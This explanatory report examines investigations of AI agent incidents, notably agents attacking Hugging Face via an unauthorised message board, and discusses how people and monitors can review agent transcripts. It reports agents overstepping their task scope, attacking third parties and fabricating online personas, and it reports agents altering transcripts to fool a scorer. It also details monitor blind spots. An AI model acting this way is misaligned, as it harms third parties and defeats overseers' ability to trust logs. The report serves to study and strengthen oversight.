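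METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. One possible cause of the understatement is that the analysts read the agents' chains of thought, in which the agents treated the board as an authority. People can be influenced in the same way, as Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines showed. Another possible cause is that the analysts ran on the same model as some of the attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators could tell these explanations apart by giving the same episode to a different company's model, and by giving it to GPT-5.6 Sol with the agents' reasoning removed.

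A charitable reading is sometimes correct. One agent wrote that one way of loading code would be "less suspicious", which sounds like an attempt to fool a person. An AI analyst argued that the agent was thinking of an automatic filter that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. METR printed this objection beside the example so readers could weigh it.

The bias matters most for METR's finding that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about deceiving people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but AI readers that tend to excuse deception would report that it was rare even if it were not. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack is more reliable, because it depends mainly on what the agents did and much less on how a reader judges their motives.

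METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. In *digital pantograph*, Sloan imagines a model that searches the transcripts of its "cousins" for misdeeds and reports that there is nothing to see. He adds that even an honest model only answers the questions it is given, whereas people who read the documents themselves also think of new ones. The investigation supports this, since an early sweep for deception missed the altered transcripts, and the investigators created a sweep for tampering only after follow-up work had found examples.

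Albergotti concludes that using AI to oversee AI currently falls short. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the AI analysts. Greenblatt notes that the analysts had trouble understanding what the agents had done, despite being about as capable as those agents. He thinks this difficulty is growing faster than the help that better models provide.

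### When the transcript itself is false

The agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, so that some recorded command results were not the real ones. They were looking for a way to fool the scorer they imagined. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that all the alterations the team saw were tests and were easy to notice.

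Even so, they undermine a basic assumption of transcript review, that the log is accurate. The engineer in the invoicing case can catch the agent's lie by comparing its closing message with the log. If the agent could alter the log, the log might show forty passing tests and match the message. She would then have to run the tests herself or find a record that the agent couldn't change.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. The sweep for tampering missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, and a more skilful alteration would be harder to find. METR argues that tampering that removes all trace of itself is far beyond these small tests, so it would have expected to see something in between if agents had got that far. This argument is good for the week METR studied but weaker for the following week, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's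 own infrastructure. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained that access, so METR couldn't entirely rule out changes to the board either.

The chains of thought helped to expose the alterations. Agents wrote excitedly about their successful tests, and a sweep found no evidence that they had tried to disguise their reasoning. The investigators aren't sure why the agents made so little effort to hide it, but suggest that OpenAI's attempts to avoid training on chains of thought may have left them unconcerned about a scorer reading their reasoning. An overseer who kept only the commands and their results would have lost some of the best evidence that those results were false.

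Investigators can also compare records from different sources. METR matched messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It also reconstructed the times of the agents' actions and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 of them. The reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes. An agent that wanted to falsify the whole story would have had to change all of these records consistently.

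### Alarms that rang, and one that might have

Some of OpenAI's alarms did work. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, but the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the message board.

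The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had not applied them to these tests. The claim is plausible, because many agents wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope."

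But this is a claim about what would have happened, and OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, to review past runs, the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to catch the same types of behaviour. Such a monitor should do well on the transcripts used to improve it. To test it, OpenAI would have to freeze the monitor and its threshold, then run it on misconduct it had not been adjusted to catch, mixed with many ordinary runs. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a 1 percent false positive rate would produce hundreds of false alarms.

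A test of the whole system would also have to include the people who receive the alerts. On June 27 they had a correct alert and an accurate explanation of it, but they let the agents continue.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between June 26 and July 13. The agreement excluded how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. Platformer objects that the public still knows very little about what happened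 in those final days.

The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI chose which data to share, supplied the AI analysts and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought in the public version, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR took no payment, and states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data, and the report would have been much worse otherwise.

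The team couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This limited what the team could learn about motives more than any other restriction. The team could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but it couldn't change the situation and see whether the agents behaved differently.

### What a replay can settle

AISI also had an incident that month. From July 25 to July 28, it was testing agents on two cybersecurity challenges, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts.

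In the worst of these, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source software project and invented several people online to press the maintainer for approval. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes AISI's statement that a human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it.

The agent may have assumed that the maintainer was simulated, since targets in cybersecurity tests usually are. Reading the transcript can't settle whether this assumption explains the attack. The agent could have assumed this without writing it down, and if it did write that everything was simulated, that could have been its real reason or a convenient justification.

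Investigators could test the excuse by replaying the scenario many times and changing one fact in half of the runs, where they would tell the agent that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test. They would then compare how often the agent attacks with and without that information.

If the attacks depend on a mistaken belief that nobody real is involved, correcting that belief should make them less common. If they stayed just as common, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence against the excuse, because the model may not believe the correction. A replay measures how often a model attacks under given conditions, so it can't show what the agent was thinking in the original run. A model that suspects a test may also behave better in the replay than in real work.

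Similar replays could test the explanations for the Hugging Face attack. AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The analysts based this on what the agents wrote. Investigators could take a saved transcript up to the moment before an agent joined, add a reliable statement that the scorer checks only the flag, and let the model continue many times in a sealed copy of the environment. If the model joined just as often with the statement as without it, curiosity about the scorer would be a poor explanation.

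A replay could also test OpenAI's view that impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, but these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that being stuck drove agents to the board, but agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked longer and so had more time to find it. Giving agents the same amount of time on solvable and impossible tasks would help separate the two explanations.

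Replaying the entire incident would be much harder, because it involved hundreds of agents influencing one another over several days, and a small difference early on could change what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available for smaller replays, but it accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, and the research model might respond differently. OpenAI had an understandable security reason to lock the research model away, and would have to run it again under much stricter isolation to let outsiders test why it attacked.

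## Dividing the work between people and machines

METR's investigators used AI to search the transcripts and judged the most important episodes themselves. Overseers who want to use this method for routine oversight need to know how human review affects the results, because having a person check a machine's verdict can make them worse.

### When people overrule a lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, hoped that people would contribute knowledge a program lacked. For example, if a traveller says she will take the Tube into London from Stansted Airport, a person may know that the Tube doesn't go there, but a program that counts types of word would miss the mistake.

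The researchers collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some people described a real plan, and others pretended that a stranger's plan was their own. The researchers trained a program on 80 percent of the statements to recognize which types of words liars and truth-tellers tended to use, and tested it on the rest. They then had 586 people judge 325 of the test statements. Some judged without help. Others saw the program's estimate as the starting position of a slider that ran from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group could move the slider anywhere, and another could move it by at most 10 points.

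| Who decided | Correct overall | Lies caught | Truths accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the program did no better than people who never saw its estimate. They moved most statements towards the truthful end, as truth bias would predict. The 10-point limit preserved most of the program's accuracy by stopping people from reversing most of its verdicts. People didn't help with the doubtful cases either. On the 180 statements the program scored between 40 and 60, it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who could overrule it.

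These judges had reasons to ignore the program. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and they were less likely to spot a mistake in a stranger's plans than in a familiar train route. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave people more reason to trust the machine in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). They showed 373 people a fictitious lie detector's verdicts on accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. They told half the participants that the detector was right 89 percent of the time, and the other half 54 percent.

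The better detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, which fell to 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The worse one went from 0.54 to 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. So people did take the detector's accuracy into account, but their adjustments still lost much of the better detector's accuracy.

People disagreed most with verdicts of "deceptive". With the better detector, they moved these verdicts towards "truthful" by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale, and moved verdicts of "truthful" the other way by only 3. The more confident a "deceptive" verdict was, the more they changed it. The scale could explain some of this, since a verdict at the very end can move in only one direction. But that would apply equally to confident verdicts of "truthful", and people changed those by about the same amount at every level of confidence.

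In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) argue that people are reluctant to accuse others of lying because a false accusation has social consequences. In their experiment, 31 percent of participants asked for a lie-detection algorithm's advice when they had the choice, and most of those followed it. According to Loconte and colleagues, people who had asked for the advice were also more likely to act on an accusation than people who were shown it without asking. A reviewer of AI transcripts is like the second group, because she receives flags without asking for them. But she is accusing a program, so the social consequences should be milder.

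### When people accept a faulty answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the stronger term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot while they worked. Without telling them, the researchers had it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one for each puzzle, with a short justification.

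In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. These figures include people who never consulted it, so weaker participants asking for help more often can't explain the drop to 32 percent. Access to the chatbot also made people about 12 percentage points more confident, although about half its answers were wrong.

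Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer from it adopted that answer 73 percent of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20 percent of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7 percent.

Shaw and Nave also found that they could reduce the problem by paying people for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent. It also made them slightly more likely to follow good advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. A 30-second time limit had the opposite effect, and people under it rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle only 6 percent of the time.

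In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw cautions that these controlled experiments with structured puzzles do not give a complete picture of how people use AI. The participants also wanted an answer, while a reviewer's job is to check one. But people who check work professionally can also accept an AI's errors. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports a study in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions when they believed an AI system had made them.

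Loconte and colleagues' participants, by contrast, resisted harsh verdicts from a machine. The tasks may explain the difference. People think they can tell when someone is lying, and Loconte's participants saw only a score. Shaw and Nave's participants faced puzzles many of them found hard, and the chatbot gave a reason for its answer. A monitor usually provides both a score and an explanation, so a reviewer could trust it too much or too little. An overseer has to measure reviewers' trust rather than assume it errs in one direction.

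### When a combination beats its better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. The combinations usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

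The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
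| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

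The researchers think it would be better to give people and machines only the parts of a task that each does best. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea remains largely untested.

These findings suggest that people may help most on cases a machine has already flagged, provided they can check evidence the machine may have misjudged. In the invoicing case, the engineer knows the program and can run the failing test herself, so she may resemble the bird-watchers more than the people reading hotel reviews. If she had only the closing message, she would be more like Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges.

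### Screening 100,000 transcripts

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and an overseer has enough reviewers to read 500. If they choose the 500 at random, even perfect reviewers would find an average of one deceptive transcript in every two samples of this size.

Now suppose a monitor reads every transcript first, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. It flags 80 of the deceptive transcripts and about 400 of the 99,900 honest ones. The reviewers have time to read all 480.

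The table assumes that careful reviewers confirm 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. For comparison, it also shows reviewers who perform as well as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, who called 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths deceptive.

| Method | Deceptive transcripts found | Honest transcripts wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
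| Perfect readers, 500 at random | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Monitor alone | 80 | 400 | 17% |
| Monitor, then careful reviewers | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| Monitor, then reviewers at laboratory rates | 38 | 156 | 19% |

The careful reviewers wrongly clear 8 deceptive transcripts but correctly clear 380 honest ones, so the flags they uphold are worth acting on. Reviewers who perform at the laboratory rates wrongly clear 42 deceptive transcripts, and the flags they uphold are hardly more reliable than the monitor's original flags. Giving these reviewers more evidence or more time would help more than adding others like them.

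Nobody has measured the 90 and 5 percent rates on real transcripts. The 90 percent rate may be realistic, because deception that a monitor flags is probably more obvious than average. The 5 percent rate could be too low, because the honest transcripts that reach the reviewers are the ones that looked suspicious. Reviewing the 480 flags takes 80 hours at ten minutes each, but 1,440 hours at three hours each, which is more than eight months of full-time work for one person.

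The result in this example also depends on the monitor's false positive rate. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 0.4, the monitor would flag about 1,080 transcripts. Reviewers who read 500 of these at random would see only 37 of the 80 deceptive ones and confirm about 33. They could find more by reading the highest-scoring transcripts first, if the deceptive transcripts tended to score higher than the false positives.

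### Measuring what the monitor misses

The monitor misses 20 deceptive transcripts, but the overseer doesn't know that. They are scattered among about 99,500 unflagged transcripts, a rate of roughly 1 in 5,000. If reviewers read 500 of these at random, there is a 90 percent chance that they will find no deception. Even then, there could be as many as 600 missed cases. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, they would have to read about 15,000.

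The overseer can measure misses with far less reading by planting test cases. She mixes 100 transcripts that she knows to be deceptive into the pile and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, she can be fairly confident that its true positive rate on such cases is between about 71 and 87 percent. Nobody has to read the unflagged transcripts, because she already knows which ones she planted.

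Planted cases can test the reviewers too. If the overseer adds transcripts known to be honest or deceptive to the queue of flagged ones, she can see whether reviewers tend to dismiss correct flags or accept false ones. She can also tell them afterwards which cases they got right. Reviewers of real transcripts seldom get the prompt feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had, because often nobody knows the right answer.

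However, planted cases show only how well the monitor catches the kinds of deception that somebody thought to plant. They can also be too easy, or share a quirk that gives them away, and feedback could then teach reviewers to recognise the quirk. Random reading is a poor way to estimate how many cases the monitor misses, but it is still useful because it may turn up a kind of misconduct that nobody had considered, which the overseer can then add to the planted set.

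### When a second detector helps

The overseer might add a probe to catch some of the 20 deceptive transcripts that the monitor misses. Suppose the probe catches 50 of the 100, also with a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. How much it adds depends on how many of those 50 the monitor missed.

| Deceptive transcripts that the probe catches | Caught by at least one detector |
|---|---|
| 50 that the monitor also catches | 80 |
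| 40 that the monitor catches and 10 that it misses | 90 |
| 30 that the monitor catches and all 20 that it misses | 100 |

The middle row shows the expected result if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. In the top row, the probe finds nothing new and could add as many as 400 false flags.

Even in the middle row, adding the probe could leave the overseer worse off. The two detectors together would flag about 890 transcripts, but the reviewers can read only 500. If they chose 500 at random, they would see about 51 deceptive transcripts and confirm 46, compared with 72 confirmed using the monitor alone. If they started with the transcripts flagged by both detectors, they would confirm about 60. To benefit from the probe, the overseer would have to raise the detectors' thresholds until the reviewers had time to read every flagged transcript, and use planted cases to check that the combination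 still caught more deception than the monitor alone.

A second detector can instead check the first one's flags. A second monitor that confirmed 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones would reduce the 480 flags to about 92, and reviewers could spend five times as long on each. But this works only if the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the same model reads the same text with similar instructions, it is likely to find the same honest transcripts suspicious. In METR's investigation, a second AI analyst defended the first one's error.

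A second detector must do better than chance on the cases that the first one gets wrong, and making different errors doesn't guarantee this. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, unaided people and the program agreed on only 47 percent of the statements, so their errors differed a great deal. But of the 100 statements that the program got wrong, people got 55 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

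A detector may catch cases that others miss if it is given different evidence, such as activations instead of text, or the log without the chain of thought. In Xu and colleagues' study, human judges and GPT-5-mini noticed different kinds of misconduct in the same transcripts, which suggests that people can sometimes catch what a model misses. The overseer can test this by running every detector on the same planted cases and counting how many only that detector catches.

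### Comparing the arrangements

People can read transcripts first, without a machine choosing which ones. This suits a small set in which every case matters, such as the twenty runs an agent makes before a firm first lets it access customers' accounts, but it would be hopeless for finding deception in the example. It is also useful when a firm starts using a new kind of agent. A monitor needs instructions and a threshold, and people who have read some ordinary runs will write better instructions and recognise which oddities are harmless.

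With machine screening and human review, a monitor reads every transcript and people judge the ones it flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes AI companies using this arrangement for the agents they use internally. The monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted. In the example, this arrangement finds 72 deceptive transcripts, but some of the damage may happen before they are found.

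With automatic blocking and human audit, the monitor stops an agent without waiting for a person, and people check afterwards whether the block was justified. In the example, the monitor would stop 80 deceptive runs and 400 honest ones. People whose honest agents were stopped would have good reason to complain, and the overseer might be tempted to raise the threshold to satisfy them. Auditors could measure the problem by checking a random sample of 100 blocked runs, which would contain about 17 deceptive runs and 83 honest ones, enough to show that most of the blocks were mistakes.

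UK AISI finds that reviewing actions afterwards is much cheaper than holding every action until a monitor has reviewed it, but gives weaker guarantees.

An overseer can combine the two by automatically blocking only flagged actions that can't be undone and leaving the other flags for a person to review later. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs include such an action and 20 of those are deceptive. At the same error rates, automatic blocking would stop 16 deceptive runs and about 8 honest ones, so two-thirds of the blocks would be correct.

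If people can release a blocked agent, their errors matter as much as they do in ordinary review. The overseer could require a second person's agreement before releasing an agent that was about to do something irreversible, but this would help only if the second person judged independently.

### Who should do which task

Monitors should do most of the screening, since no team of people could read 100,000 transcripts. A developer can also run probes on everything with little extra computation, but it should first check that the probes catch planted cases of deception that the monitors miss.

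People should judge the flags when they can check evidence, and those who know the work best should take the hardest cases. A reviewer can guard against automation bias by reading the log and writing down a provisional verdict before she opens the monitor's explanation. To keep her from wrongly dismissing a flag, the overseer can require her to first name the evidence that clears the transcript. This requirement restricts only reviewers who have no evidence, while a fixed limit like Kleinberg and Verschuere's would also stop a well-informed engineer from correcting a clear mistake. Nobody has tested either rule on AI transcripts.

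Some flagged cases will need a longer investigation, in which people decide what to look for and machines do most of the searching. If the engineer suspects that her agent has switched off tests before, she can have a monitor search a year of logs for every such command, then read the matches herself. She should also decide which runs to repeat and what to change in them, while the machine can rerun them and count the results.

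Setting a threshold is partly arithmetic and partly a decision about which errors matter most. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the monitor's true positive rate from 80 to 90 percent and its false positive rate from 0.4 to 1.5 percent. The monitor would then flag 10 more deceptive transcripts and about 1,100 more honest ones. At ten minutes per flag, the extra reviewing would take 185 hours, or 18.5 hours for each additional deceptive transcript. That may be too much time to spend catching a minor false report, but very little if the transcript reveals an attack on another company. A person should make this decision and record the reasons, because a detector's score doesn't measure how much a missed case matters.

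The people who test a detector should not be the people who built it. A developer who knows how the detector works may unintentionally write the kind of test case it was designed to catch. Language models can help by writing many varied test cases, but someone has to confirm that each case is correctly labeled as deceptive or honest. The testers should also keep some cases secret from the team that adjusts the detector, so that the team can't tune it to pass them.

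### Who answers for the decision

Involving people can be justified even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between people working with a machine and people working alone. Loconte and colleagues note strong disapproval of leaving decisions to machines in legal settings, where the outcome directly affects someone's life. A named person can explain a decision, answer questions about it and take responsibility if it was wrong.

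But adding a person doesn't guarantee any of this. Someone who has to approve hundreds of flags in an afternoon can't explain each one, and if she follows the monitor every time, she takes the blame for decisions she didn't really make. If she overrules it at random, she lets through deception that harms other people. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for decisions they have the time and information to make, such as where to set the threshold, which actions to block and what to do about a confirmed alert. OpenAI's on-call staff had a correct alert on June 27, so it is reasonable to ask people to justify the decision to let the tests continue.

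Accountability also requires a record that someone can understand. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that making systems more capable must not make them harder to scrutinize. Besides the Hugging Face case, they list other incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. If nobody can reconstruct what an agent did and why, it is hard to establish whether its developer, its user or someone else was at fault.

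Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

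Requiring separate confirmation is sensible, because two people who confer can share an error. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Shaw and Nave didn't test warnings, but their participants accepted most of the wrong answers even with payment and immediate feedback. An organisation could follow the article more effectively by measuring how often its overseers correct planted mistakes. The right to reverse a system's output can also lower accuracy, as it did for Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, so overseers need enough evidence to use it well. The article probably wouldn't apply to the invoicing agent, because the Act doesn't treat speeding up an invoicing program as a high-risk use.

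### Testing monitors from inside the company

Outsiders can't tell from published figures how well a company's whole system of oversight works. GovAI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only obvious misconduct.

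In the example, if a filter between the monitor and the careful reviewers discarded a quarter of the deceptive transcripts it received, the reviewers would confirm only 54 instead of 72, but a company that reported only the first stage could still publish a figure of 80 percent. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report how much of their models' output they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

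Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, wants outside evaluators to check developers' safety claims from inside the company. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents, or how its staff respond to an alert. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them, much as independent auditors do in other industries.

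monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this method to monitors. They propose six claims for evaluators to test, among them that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect agents operating outside its control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. They leave aside sandboxes and other ways to limit damage, and ask whether anyone would notice an agent that was evading its monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately.

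Coverage is easy to overlook because a monitor's accuracy is measured only on the runs it reads. If the monitor in the example read only 80 percent of the runs and deception was spread evenly, it would make about 58 catches instead of 72. It would make even fewer if agents misbehaved more often in the runs it didn't read. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the agents' flaws.

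Apollo Research has begun a pilot in which six of its staff will spend four months working inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR's investigators had only six days there. Apollo's staff will examine, among other things, whether agents try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

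GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, recommending continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. It says every assessment should cover three areas, one of which is the monitoring of internal agents. A single four-month visit can't show whether oversight remains effective as a company replaces its models and monitors.

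Apollo also stands to gain if companies pay more attention to monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, it is building a monitoring tool for coding agents called Watcher. This is a reason for other organisations to run such tests too, though not to dismiss Apollo's proposals.

Access alone will give the evaluators little evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). They would learn most by testing the whole process without warning. They could plant a realistic deceptive transcript among the day's ordinary runs, check whether the monitor flags it and a reviewer confirms it, and time how long the alert takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agents.
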